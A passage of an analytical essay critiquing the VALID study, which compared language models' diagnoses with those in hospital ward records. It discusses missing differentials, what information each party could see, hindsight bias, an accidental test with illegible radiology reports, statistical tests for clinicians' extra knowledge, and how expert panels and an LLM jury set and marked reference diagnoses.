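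*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* applied a stricter test by comparing notes with recordings of 49 visits to 11 clinicians of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Of the 49 notes, 45 contained an assessment and plan, but only 31 accurately reflected what was said about problems that patients raised, and only 21 did so for problems that clinicians raised. Most notes left out some part of the visit. These were outpatient visits, where one clinician often sees the same patient again and can rely on memory. Ward teams change every shift, so they have more reason to write things down, but they also have more patients to write about.

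Sometimes a record contains too little to judge the diagnosis. *Medical errors in primary care clinics* found diagnostic errors in 3.6% of records, but its reviewers called the diagnosis inconclusive in 61.9% because the documentation was inadequate. Some records contained only a diagnosis. The clinics relied heavily on medical assistants, so these figures are no guide to hospital doctors. The study's method is more instructive, because its reviewers could decline to judge, whereas VALID's jury scored the ward clinicians on all 300 patients.

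### What missing differentials cost the ward in VALID

S3 does not score reasoning, which the ward's records did not contain, so the ward lost no marks directly for not explaining its diagnoses. It did lose marks for its differential diagnoses, which averaged 1.99 out of 5.

The table splits GPT-5.1's lead over the ward into its three parts, using the jury's raw scores. Each part is GPT-5.1's score minus the ward's, multiplied by the weight.

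| | GPT-5.1 | Ward | Difference | Weight in S3 | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.36 | 2.72 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.26 (30%) |
| Differential | 3.04 | 1.99 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 (25%) |
| Safety | 3.50 | 2.54 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.38 (45%) |
| S3 | 3.35 | 2.50 | 0.85 | | 0.85 |

The differential diagnosis scale directly accounts for only about a quarter of GPT-5.1's lead, because it has half the weight of each of the other two scales. If the ward clinicians had matched GPT-5.1's differentials and changed nothing else, they would still have been 0.64 points behind.

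Another way to check is to drop the differential score and weight the other two equally. GPT-5.1 then gets (3.36 + 3.50) / 2 = 3.43 and the ward (2.72 + 2.54) / 2 = 2.63. The gap is 0.80, hardly smaller than before, because the model also led on the two remaining scores. Short differential lists in the notes therefore cannot explain the whole result.

The same calculation gives similar results for the other models, with the differential's share of the lead ranging from 18% for Gemini 3 Pro to 32% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

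Missing differentials don't account for all of this quarter, since some ward doctors presumably wrote a full list that was wrong. The average mark doesn't distinguish missing lists from wrong ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a third of the 300 records had no differential and that each of those got the minimum mark of 1. The remaining records would then have averaged about 2.5, so ward doctors who wrote a list would have done as well as the weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. VALID's team could count the records with no differential, because its medical officers recorded the differentials one by one.

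The ward's differential score was 1.99 in both the Balanced and the Discordant subsets, although its diagnosis score was 0.30 points lower in the Discordant one. The models' differential scores also changed little, falling by about 0.05 on average. The differential scale seems insensitive to whatever made the Discordant cases harder, so the ward's unchanged score is weak evidence of a fixed habit of writing short lists. Human scorers also agreed with one another less on this scale than on any other.

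### Why a quarter may be too low

Safety contributed more to GPT-5.1's lead than diagnosis or the differential did, and information missing from the notes may have lowered the ward's safety score as well. Rouillard and colleagues report that the jury rated how dangerous a diagnosis would be using the primary and secondary diagnoses, the differential and the clinical reasoning. The prompt did not specify how much weight each should have. Models' entries included all of these, while the ward's had no reasoning and, it seems, often listed few alternative diagnoses.

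Two doctors might both record pneumonia as Mrs Adams's diagnosis, but only one might add that pulmonary embolism remains possible because of her recent flight, and that she should have a scan if she does not improve. A scorer assessing how dangerous it would be to treat her based on each entry would reasonably prefer the fuller one, even though both doctors might have done the same thing the next morning.

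The published averages are weak evidence that something like this happened. All ten models scored 0.04 to 0.17 points higher on safety than on diagnosis, while the ward scored 0.18 points lower on safety than on diagnosis. The same reversal appears in both the Balanced and the Discordant cases, so the way the team selected patients is unlikely to explain it.

We can make a rough estimate from the four lowest-scoring models, which are the closest to the ward in quality. On average, they scored 0.08 points higher on safety than on diagnosis. If the ward had too, its safety score would have been 2.80 instead of 2.54, and those 0.26 points would add 0.10 to its S3 score. Adding the 0.21 from the differential gives 0.31, a little over a third of GPT-5.1's lead.

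The third explanation is a guess, and a less comfortable one could also account for the pattern. The ward clinicians' mistakes may have been more dangerous than the models'. If the clinicians tended to miss urgent diseases while the models tended to get minor ones wrong, the ward's lower safety score would be justified.

Some of the jury's marking also counts against a large effect. Rouillard and colleagues found only weak correlations, from 0.09 to 0.34, between the jury models' marks for the differential and their other marks. In one case, a human panel rated an answer as dangerous because of errors in its differential, while the jury recognised the correct main diagnosis but missed those errors. If errors in the differential have so little effect on the jury's other marks, omitting it might have little effect too.

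But about nine in ten of the diagnoses behind those correlations came from models, which had to supply a list. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about how the jury treats an entry with no list, and none about how it treats missing reasoning, which affected every ward entry.

The project's two papers disagree about whether the jury received the expert panel's reasoning. Rouillard and colleagues write that the jury's prompt included this reasoning along with the panel's diagnoses, while the main VALID paper describes a jury with no access to it. If Rouillard and colleagues are right, the jury was comparing a fully argued reference with a bare ward entry, which would make it more likely that this difference affected the safety score.

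The team could settle most of this with little extra work by deleting the reasoning from the models' answers, shortening their differentials to the length ward doctors usually write, and having the jury mark them again. Any fall in the models' safety scores would be due to presentation, because the diagnoses would be the same.

### Whether silence in the record is a fault of care

One view is that the ward deserved to lose these marks, because the next clinician acts on the record, and a possibility that nobody wrote down may be lost when the doctor who thought of it goes home. If Mrs Adams becomes more breathless overnight, the doctor on call will open her file. That doctor has a reason to order the scan if the file lists pulmonary embolism as a possibility, but will more naturally change the antibiotic if it lists only pneumonia. Chen and colleagues point out that clinicians often repeat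 a previous clinician's label in their own notes, sometimes by copying and pasting, which can anchor later thinking on the first guess.

A short list can also mean that the doctor stopped thinking too soon. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Automated Workplace-Based Assessment* (2023) identifies premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) and failure to establish a sufficient differential as major sources of diagnostic error. Most of the errors Marx and colleagues found on Swiss wards fit this description. Some of the ward's poor differentials in VALID surely arose this way, and a model that supplied the missing possibilities would have helped.

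The opposing view is that the score measures how doctors write and tells us little about how they think. Doctors act on judgements they never record, such as when they ask a nurse to watch a patient's leg or mention a worry at handover. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that differences in physicians' performance do not always show in the medical record. Research on diagnostic errors has the same difficulty. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* notes that reviewers judging a case in hindsight often lack details of the clinical situation.

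Test orders are the clearest example. When a doctor requests a CT scan of the lung arteries, the request is good evidence that they suspect a clot, even if their notes never mention one. VALID credited the ward with such a suspicion only if someone had also written it in the diagnosis or the differential.

Both views are partly right, and the choice between them depends on what a hospital wants to know. The ward's score of 1.99 is a real weakness if the hospital wants fuller notes, and a model could probably help with that. But the differential and safety scores are poor evidence of whether a model has better judgement than the hospital's doctors. The diagnosis scale is a better place to start on that question, because doctors nearly always write down some diagnosis. Only 9 of the 865 forms that Chen and colleagues collected had none, although a fifth of the single diagnoses were only a symptom,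 a sign or a laboratory result.

On the diagnosis scale, GPT-5.1 scored 0.64 points higher than the ward, and Claude 4.1 Opus scored 0.19 points higher. Omissions affect this scale too, because a doctor may treat a patient's high blood pressure without listing it as a secondary diagnosis. A few unlisted conditions could plausibly explain a lead of 0.19 but are much less likely to explain one of 0.64. The stronger models' diagnoses were therefore probably better than those in the ward's records, even with a generous allowance for what doctors didn't write down.

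### Asking clinicians what they think at the time

The most direct way to separate judgement from documentation is to ask the treating clinicians what they think when they make the decision. At admission, a doctor would fill in a short form with the leading diagnosis, a ranked list of alternatives, a confidence rating and anything already ruled out. A model would complete the same form using only the information in the file at that time. The doctor would fill in the form again after the first consultant review and at discharge. Scorers would then compare the doctor's answers with the model's.

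Chen and colleagues propose adding a line under "working diagnosis" on which doctors rate their certainty from 1 to 10. They warn that doctors may behave differently when they know someone is studying their notes, and that they have little time for another form. They cite a study of a standardised form for referring patients to intensive care, which only about a third of clinicians used. Some of those who used it said it had made them notice blind spots in their thinking.

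If the form makes doctors think harder, that is good for patients, but the answers no longer represent ordinary ward judgement. A trial could deal with this by randomly assigning patients to have either the usual note alone or the usual note followed by the form, which doctors would not see until they had finished the note. For each patient in the second group, the same scorers would mark both the note and the form. The difference between the marks would estimate what doctors know but leave out of their notes, and any remaining lead the model had over the form would be better evidence about judgement than its lead over the notes. Comparing the usual notes in the two groups would show whether repeated use of the form had changed how doctors work.

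Researchers can also capture doctors' thinking without a form. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* reviews methods such as having doctors think aloud while they work through a case and searching recorded consultations for words like "probably" and "maybe". Researchers can observe doctors directly too, though doctors may object. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, researchers followed 12 physicians through 240 encounters to compare what they did with what they documented, without at first telling them the full purpose. When the physicians learned of the deception, three withdrew over privacy, leaving 180 encounters.

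Schwartz and colleagues used actors who visited primary care practices as ordinary patients. Since the researchers know what an actor's case calls for, they can judge the doctor's care without relying on the doctor's note. The method suits a short clinic visit but would be hard to use on a ward, where an actor would have to stay for days and have abnormal results on tests such as CT scans.

Few studies have recorded how certain clinicians were when they made a decision. Chen and colleagues cite a systematic review that found only nine, all of which used rating scales. In one of them, patients whose doctors were very uncertain about a diagnosis of heart failure stayed longer in hospital and were more likely to die or return within a year. The doctors' doubts evidently contained information about the patients, much of which an ordinary record would have left out. The review predates today's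 language models, and no published study appears to have collected a diagnosis, a differential and a confidence rating from ward clinicians as they worked and then compared them with a language model's.

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, an intensive care study, comes closer than VALID to capturing clinical judgement because its clinicians gave structured answers. At three stages, as more data became available, two experienced specialists and a ChatGPT model estimated the risk that patients with bleeding around the brain would later lose the blood supply to part of it. In the main analysis, the model was no worse than the specialists at any stage, within a margin set in advance.

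But the specialists had to choose one of four risk categories, while the model gave a probability, which can rank two patients who would fall in the same category. When the researchers reduced the model's probabilities to the same four categories, they could no longer show that it was as good as the specialists at the first stage. Any trial on a ward would therefore have to give doctors and models the same answer scale as well as the same questions. The model gave false reassurance less often than the specialists, but the researchers attributed this to its general tendency to rate risks higher. Its stated confidence was not a reliable guide to whether it was right.

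## Differences in what the clinician, the model and the expert panel could see

Asking ward doctors what they think at the time would capture reasoning they don't write down, but a model would still lack many of the facts behind it. If a doctor suspects a clot because a patient looks worse than she did an hour ago, the model can't get that observation from her file. The model also benefits from the doctors' choice of tests, their notes and their interpretations of scans, which are all in the file. VALID's expert panels worked from the file too, so a diagnosis that depended on something seen only at the bedside could easily have counted as a mistake.

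### What each of them had to work with

The table shows what information the ward clinicians, the models and the panels had in VALID, according to Bassett and colleagues. The ward column partly describes ordinary hospital practice, because the study did not record what each doctor had looked at.

| | Ward clinicians | Models | Expert panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Questioned and examined in person | No contact | No contact |
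| Notes | Wrote them, and also talked to colleagues | Transcribed copies | Transcribed copies |
| Laboratory results | As they arrived | All at once | All at once |
| Scans | Original images | At most 90 frames per scan | The same reduced scans |
| Radiology reports | As they arrived | All at once, as pictures of the page | All at once |

A written finding contains less than the doctor observed. A doctor who writes "calves normal" knows whether they examined the calves carefully with a tape measure or glanced at them at the end of a long shift, but a reader can't tell which from those words. If the notes don't mention the calves, a reader can't tell whether they were normal or nobody looked.

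The medical officers who compiled the files gave priority to notes by registrars and consultants. Bassett and colleagues report that they copied the doctors' wording without tidying it up. But a nurse is often the first to notice that a patient has become confused or stopped eating, and these observations may not have reached the file unless a senior doctor repeated them.

The diagnoses of VALID's patients probably depended less on bedside impressions than those of hospital patients in general. VALID excluded patients whose files lacked a presenting complaint, a history or an examination. Of the 539 patients, 178 had disorders of the brain and nervous system, for which a scan often settles the diagnosis. Only five had skin (two), psychiatric (two) or musculoskeletal (one) conditions, for which doctors rely heavily on looking, touching and talking. It is unknown how often a bedside finding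 decided the diagnosis in the remaining cases.

### Clinicians' suspicions in the laboratory record

A laboratory record shows both a test's result and that a clinician wanted the test at a particular time. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how useful the second piece of information is for predicting survival. They tried to predict which of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year would be alive about three years later. For each of 272 common tests, they compared predictions from the result with predictions from the timing, meaning the hour and weekday of the order and the time since the last test of the same kind. Every prediction also accounted for age, sex and race.

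For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), having had the test was associated with higher or lower odds of survival, whatever the result. The researchers could compare results with timing for 174 tests where one or both improved the prediction of survival. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of these (68%).

The white blood cell count, which rises in many infections, shows why. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well, so the time of a test reflected how worried they were. Part of the difference in survival arose because patients tested at 4 am were more likely to be inpatients, but some of it remained after adjusting for this.

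Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models, which considered one kind of test at a time and predicted survival rather than a diagnosis. A language model that reads the notes and all the results has much less need for information about the timing of tests.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) went further in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, training neural networks on hospital bills from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The bills listed what staff did but contained no test results, vital signs or notes. One heart attack patient's first-day charges included an ECG, two tests for troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle), aspirin, heparin and a bed with a heart monitor. Most doctors could guess from these charges that their colleagues suspected a heart attack.

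The networks received the charges from the first day and basic personal and admission details, and predicted three outcomes. The table compares their AUCs with those of an earlier model that had full electronic records, including notes and results. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

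| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model with scores like these may be repeating a suspicion that the clinician already has. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it. The full-record model's data came from two hospitals and different patients, so the comparison is rough. Simpler models given only personal and admission details, without first-day charges, captured most of the predictive signal, so clinicians' choices account for only part of the networks' success.

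A model that depends on clinicians' suspicions can perform well on old records but be less useful in practice. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* gives the example of an algorithm for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that reportedly relied on antibiotic orders. An alert about a possible infection is of little use once a doctor has ordered antibiotics.

Some newer sepsis models depend less on such clues. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, at four American sites, where its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The range fell only to 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers measured it against the time clinicians showed they had recognised sepsis by ordering antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across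 Different Sepsis Definitions* found that discarding predictions made after doctors had ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUC for two of three definitions of sepsis. For one of those two, however, discarding predictions made after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75.

These were specialised prediction models, and nobody has run the same check on VALID's language models, which received the whole file with no cut-off. The VALID team also excluded patients whose files lacked an essential test for the suspected condition, such as a brain scan for a suspected stroke, so the remaining files contained evidence of what the doctors had suspected. If Mrs Adams had been in the study, her file would have contained the CT scan that a senior doctor ordered after seeing her swollen calf, and a model that named pulmonary embolism would have been right largely because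 of that doctor.

The ward clinicians had the scan too, so having it does not explain why the models outscored them. But because the models had the scan, their scores are limited evidence of how well a model would do on the first day, or in a hospital where nobody had thought to order one.

### Hindsight and first impressions in the notes

Doctors who already know the diagnosis tend to record the symptoms that fit it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, tried to measure how much this helps a model. They used records of emergency admissions and gave four language models different versions of the same 1,053 patients' stories. The models had to choose among 50 disease groups for each patient.

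One version was close to what staff knew when the patient arrived: sex, main complaint, vital signs and past history. From this, the models chose correctly for 25.4% of patients. A second version was the kind of summary that researchers often use to test models, written by another model from the later record. The models reached 39.7% with this summary and 45.3% with the history section of the discharge summary. Deleting disease names lowered all three figures by a few points but left the gaps between them as wide as before.

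The gaps of 14 and 20 points are the most that hindsight could account for. The arrival version lacked the emergency doctor's account of the present illness, which the database did not contain, and some of the extra information in the later versions was surely available on the first day. The four models were also small and much weaker than those in VALID.

VALID was less exposed to this problem than tests based on rewritten discharge summaries, because the medical officers copied the clinicians' own notes. But a consultant who writes a note after the scan result arrives already knows which symptoms mattered. If the registrar wrote "breathless, recent flight" and the emergency doctor wrote "cough, fever, breathless", a model has an easier task with the registrar's note.

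Clinicians' notes can also mislead models. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 difficult published cases and eight language models in 21 configurations. Each model first listed possible diagnoses on its own. It then received the case again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and proposed next steps, along with an instruction to do its own analysis.

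When the clinician's list contained the right answer, the models included it an average of 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. Some of this gain was copying, but the study could not determine how much. When the clinician's list omitted the right answer, the models included it 5.4 points less often. The older GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting lost none. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which was also in VALID, lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, depending on the setting.

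The stronger models are therefore fairly resistant to a wrong first impression. Lopez and colleagues found that telling three models that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy they had lost because of a misleading list. Ward notes often omit the clinician's uncertainty, as Chen and colleagues found in London.

If the notes in VALID's files included the ward's working diagnoses, they would have moved the models' answers closer to the ward's, whether the ward was right or wrong. The comparison would then understate how differently the models and the ward would diagnose the same patient independently. The team could check this by deleting every working diagnosis from the notes and running the models again.

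### An accidental experiment with radiology reports

A radiologist's report is the clearest example of clinical judgement in the file, because it states what a specialist concluded from the scan. VALID's team discovered by accident how much these reports helped the models. While reviewing the tie-breaker cases, the team found that the models had received the scans normally but each report as an image of only 128 by 128 pixels, far too small for a person to read. The team reran all the cases with legible reports and published those results as its main findings.

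Bassett and colleagues give both sets of scores for seven of the ten models. They use S4, the composite that includes reasoning.

| | Legible reports | Illegible reports | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.28 | 2.90 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.26 | 3.05 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.98 | 2.82 | 0.16 |
| o3 | 3.25 | 3.10 | 0.15 |
| o4-mini | 2.92 | 2.78 | 0.15 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.26 | 3.17 | 0.09 |
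| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.90 | 2.91 | −0.01 |

(The falls don't always match the rounded scores exactly.)

The average fall was 0.16 points, and six of the seven models did worse without the radiologist's words, although they had the images. This suggests that they were not very good at reading the scans themselves. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes a small test that also suggests this. Five recent models interpreted a head CT, and one of them mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. The distinction matters for treatment because drugs that dissolve a clot can make a bleed fatal.

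The models in VALID also received fewer images than the radiologist did, because the team cut every long scan to 90 frames, with gaps of up to 10 millimetres between images. A small clot could fall within such a gap, and a model or a panel could then learn of it only from the report in the file.

The results of the two Claude models changed least, possibly because the models answered only about 65% of the cases. They accepted no more than 100 images, so they could not answer for many of the patients with several scans, who presumably also had the most reports to lose. This is a guess, and Bassett and colleagues do not explain the result for Claude 4.1 Opus.

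The experiment could understate or overstate the value of the reports. Doctors often copy a radiologist's conclusion into their notes, so the models may have received some of it anyway, which would make the measured effect too small. But an illegible picture of a report may be worse than no report, which would make the effect too large. In a few trials with only the illegible reports and no scans, models sometimes invented diagnoses.

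The reports don't fully explain the models' lead over the ward. Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 0.74 points on S3, the composite that allows a comparison with the ward. If its S3 had fallen by 0.37 points, as its S4 did, it would have kept half of that lead. On the same assumption, the other six models would also have stayed ahead. But a hospital with a scanner and too few radiologists, where cheap diagnostic help would be most welcome, should expect results closer to the lower scores.

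The expert panels read the same reports as the model. If a radiologist overlooked a clot, both the panel and the model could miss it, and the model's diagnosis would then be scored as correct.

### How a reference diagnosis made from the file can reverse a ranking

A panel that sees only the file can rank a model above ward clinicians even when the clinicians are more accurate. The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates for VALID or any other study.

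Suppose that 15% of patients can be diagnosed only from a bedside finding that nobody wrote down. The ward clinicians always diagnose these patients correctly, while the panel and the model always get them wrong. The files of the other 85% contain enough information to make the diagnosis, and the panel diagnoses these patients most accurately.

| | Share of patients | Ward correct | Model correct | Panel correct |
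|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a bedside finding reveals the diagnosis | 15% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The file is sufficient | 85% | 75% | 80% | 90% |

The true accuracy of each is the average over both groups:

Ward = 0.15 × 1.00 + 0.85 × 0.75 = 79%

Model = 0.15 × 0 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

The ward is 11 points better. But the researchers don't know the true diagnoses and count an answer as correct when it matches the panel's. In the bedside group, the ward never matches the panel, because the ward is right and the panel is wrong. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer as the panel for 80% of these patients, since both have read the same misleading file. Where the file is sufficient, an answer matches if both it and the panel's are correct:

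Ward = 0.15 × 0 + 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 57%

Model = 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 73%

The model now appears to be 16 points better.

The calculation treats each diagnosis as either right or wrong, whereas VALID gave marks from 1 to 5. For cases where the file is sufficient, it also assumes that the panel's mistakes are independent of the ward's and the model's, and that two wrong answers never match. If wrong answers sometimes matched in those cases, both scores would rise by at most about two points.

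The 80% agreement widens the gap but doesn't cause the reversal. If the model never repeated the panel's mistakes in the bedside group, it would score 61%, still ahead of the ward clinicians' 57%.

The share of patients in the bedside group matters most. If it were below about 5%, the model would be more accurate than the ward clinicians, and scoring against the panel would rank them correctly but could still exaggerate the difference. With 3% of patients in the bedside group, the model's true lead would be about 2 points, but its lead when scored against the panel would be about 7. With no patients in that group, the true lead would be 5 points and the measured lead 4.5.

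To be more accurate than the model, the ward clinicians must also make good use of what they see. If they reached the right diagnosis for only a quarter of the bedside group, their true accuracy would be 67.5%, just below the model's 68%.

Patients leave the bedside group when someone writes the finding down or orders a test because of it. Mrs Adams's swollen calf led to a CT scan, and after that anyone could make the diagnosis from her file, even if nobody had recorded the calf. The remaining patients are those whose doctors recognised and treated an illness without confirming it with a test or explaining how they knew. VALID required laboratory results and at least one other kind of investigation, such as a scan or an ECG, so it probably included few such patients. Nobody can tell from the files whether they made up 1% or 10%, and the panels' own errors are a separate problem.

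### A statistical test for knowledge beyond the record

Researchers can test whether clinicians know something that the recorded data do not contain, even when they can't say what it is. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a method that needs three things for each patient: the recorded data, X; the clinician's decision, Ŷ; and the eventual outcome, Y. The test starts from the assumption that clinicians add nothing, which in symbols is

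Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

In words, once the recorded data are known, the clinician's decision gives no further information about the outcome. The test then checks how well this assumption fits what happened:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count how many of the clinicians' decisions turned out to be wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the two patients' decisions. Then count the errors again.
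4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and see how often the swapped decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

Suppose two patients have the same recorded data, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. If the doctor had only that data, the choice between them was arbitrary, and swapping the decisions should be as likely to help as to harm. If swapping nearly always makes things worse across many such pairs, the doctor could tell the patients apart by something outside the data.

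Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract at the emergency departments of three American hospitals. The decision was whether to admit each patient. An admission counted as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home counted as wrong if the patient died or had to be admitted within 30 days. The recorded data were the nine items in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk measure based on blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests and a few facts about the patient.

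The doctors appear to have done worse than the score. They admitted 86% of the patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct by this definition. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been correct for 60% of patients. It would also have admitted 98% of those who needed admission, while the doctors admitted 99% of them.

The test nevertheless showed that the doctors knew something the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the decisions changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs, increasing it in 42 and reducing it in 2. If the doctors had known nothing extra, a result this lopsided would be as unlikely as getting at most two tails in 44 coin tosses, which has a probability of less than one in ten billion.

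A clinician can therefore be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information that would make the algorithm more accurate. So the ward clinicians' lower scores in VALID don't show that their opinions would add nothing to a model's diagnoses.

The doctors had information beyond the nine items in the score, but some of it may have been elsewhere in the record. For example, Alur and colleagues mention blood-thinning drugs, which make bleeding worse and are not part of the score. A language model that read the whole file might find them in a list of medicines. The test also shows only that the doctors had extra information. It does not directly measure how much that information would improve decisions.

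Decisions can also change outcomes. Only admitted patients can have urgent treatment during that stay, so admitting a patient might itself make the decision more likely to be counted as correct. In these hospitals, a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, and the researchers could see which patients returned. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The test would not work on VALID's data because it would have to use the panel's diagnosis as the outcome. The panel made that diagnosis from the file before evaluating the ward's answer, so nothing the ward knew beyond the file could have influenced it. The test would therefore find no extra knowledge even if the ward had a great deal.

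A ward study would need an outcome that doesn't come from the notes. For pulmonary embolism, the outcome could be a CT scan read by a radiologist who didn't know what the ward doctor thought. The doctor would have to record a judgement before the scan, and the researchers would have to save the patient's file as it stood at that moment.

They would also need a way to pair patients. Two people can easily have the same nine values, but no two have the same notes, scans and blood results. Alur and colleagues allow for a simpler version that pairs patients by an algorithm's prediction. A language model would estimate each patient's probability of pulmonary embolism from the saved file, and the researchers would pair patients with the same estimate. If the doctors could tell which of the two had a clot, they would know something that the model's estimate didn't reflect. This version can't prove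 that the knowledge came from the bedside, because a better model might extract it from the same file.

Some hospital staff have already recorded predictions that researchers could check against test results. In *How good is our diagnostic intuition?*, nurses and doctors caring for critically ill children predicted whether a blood culture would grow bacteria. They made 398 predictions about 135 cultures, 20 of which were positive. The predictions were correct 82% of the time when the culture was positive and 69% when it was negative.

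The hardest problem with using such data is that many patients are never tested. In the same study, staff filled in the form for 266 episodes of possible sepsis, but nobody ordered a culture in 131 of them, so those predictions could not be compared with a result. Doctors presumably ordered fewer cultures for the children they thought least likely to be infected. A ward study that counted only tested patients would likewise leave out many patients in whom a doctor had confidently, and perhaps correctly, ruled out a disease. Giving everyone a CT scan would be wrong, so the researchers would have to follow the untested patients for some weeks or months to see whether a missed clot became apparent.

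## Expert panels and language models as judges of the right diagnosis

Specialists set VALID's reference diagnoses from the patient's file, without following patients after discharge, which takes weeks or months. An LLM Jury then marked most of the answers against those diagnoses. Every score in the study depends on the specialists and the jury, and both make mistakes.

### Settling a diagnosis when no single test can

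A CT scan can confirm or rule out a clot in Mrs Adams's lungs, but many ward patients have an illness for which no such test exists. An old man's confusion may come from an infection, a new medicine, early dementia, or all three. Researchers who need a correct diagnosis for him have to work it out from imperfect evidence.

Later tests often show that a first impression was wrong, but doctors order them mainly for patients they are worried about. A study that relies on later tests therefore tends to miss diseases that nobody suspected.

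Follow-up can cover every patient. *Symptom checkers*, a paper on testing apps that suggest diagnoses to the public, recommends a "delayed-type reference standard", in which clinicians wait for a set period, find out by phone or other means how each patient's symptoms developed, and then decide what the illness was. Researchers seldom do this. Of nine relevant studies of real patients, seven took the diagnosis from medical records. Follow-up also has a weakness, because treatment changes what happens next. If Mrs Adams recovers after receiving both antibiotics and blood thinners, her recovery fits either diagnosis.

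A post-mortem can reveal disease directly, but only in people who have died, and they are not representative of the patients who went home. Some of the disease it finds may also have developed after the doctors made their diagnosis.

Expert panels decide on a diagnosis by weighing whatever evidence is available. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used them, most often for psychiatric, heart or lung disease. Of the 63 studies that gave the size of the panel, 29 had two members and 18 had three. The reviewers thought this low, since researchers use panels when the diagnosis is hard. Only 21 studies gave the panel any information from follow-up, and 67 left out details needed to repeat the procedure. *The LEADING guideline* has since set reporting standards for these panels.

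Panels are prone to incorporation bias, which arises when their evidence includes the result of the test under study. A panel that has read a new kind of scan will tend to agree with it, making the scan look more accurate than it is. Withholding the scan prevents this but leaves the panel with less evidence. In two of the 81 studies, the panel diagnosed each patient twice, first without the result and then with it, which shows how much the result changed the panel's diagnoses.

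In 33 of the 58 studies that described their diagnostic categories, the panel had to declare the disease present or absent, even when it was unsure. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018) simulated such panels in *Dichotomization of the reference standard* and found that forcing a yes or no on uncertain cases can bias the measured accuracy of the test under study.

### How VALID's panels reached their diagnoses

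VALID's specialists examined each case separately before they met, which limits how far a confident colleague can sway the other. They wrote down their own primary, secondary and differential diagnoses and their reasoning before they read the ward diagnosis, and then graded one model's answer for the same case. Because of this order, neither the ward diagnosis nor a model's answer could shape the reference.

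The panels were not fully independent of the ward, because they also read the ward doctors' notes. If a consultant wrote "treat as PE", for example, the panel could see what she thought. This pulls the reference diagnosis towards the ward's opinion and would make the ward's scores too high. The panels' lack of bedside information has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

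Rouillard and colleagues thank more than 30 physicians for serving on the panels, so different pairs chose the reference diagnosis for different patients. Bertens and colleagues advise having the same people assess every patient where possible, because that makes the decisions more consistent, but this was hardly realistic with 300 long files. The published description of the panels' task doesn't mention asking them to rate how sure they were. Such ratings would have let the team check whether the models still did better on the cases where the panels were most certain.

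The more serious gap is that no second pair of specialists of equal standing diagnosed a random sample of the patients again. The team's re-score panels only marked 30 of the models' answers, using the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning without seeing the patient's file. Their marks therefore measure how consistently specialists use a scale from 1 to 5, but not how often a second pair would have named a different disease. Bertens and colleagues say it is easy to repeat a sample of a panel's diagnoses, but only 17 of the 81 studies they reviewed gave any figure for agreement.

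### How closely the LLM Jury agreed with specialists

The jury consisted of Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Each received the panel's diagnosis and the answer being graded, but not the patient's file, and gave a whole-number score from 1 to 5 on each scale. The final mark was the average of the three scores.

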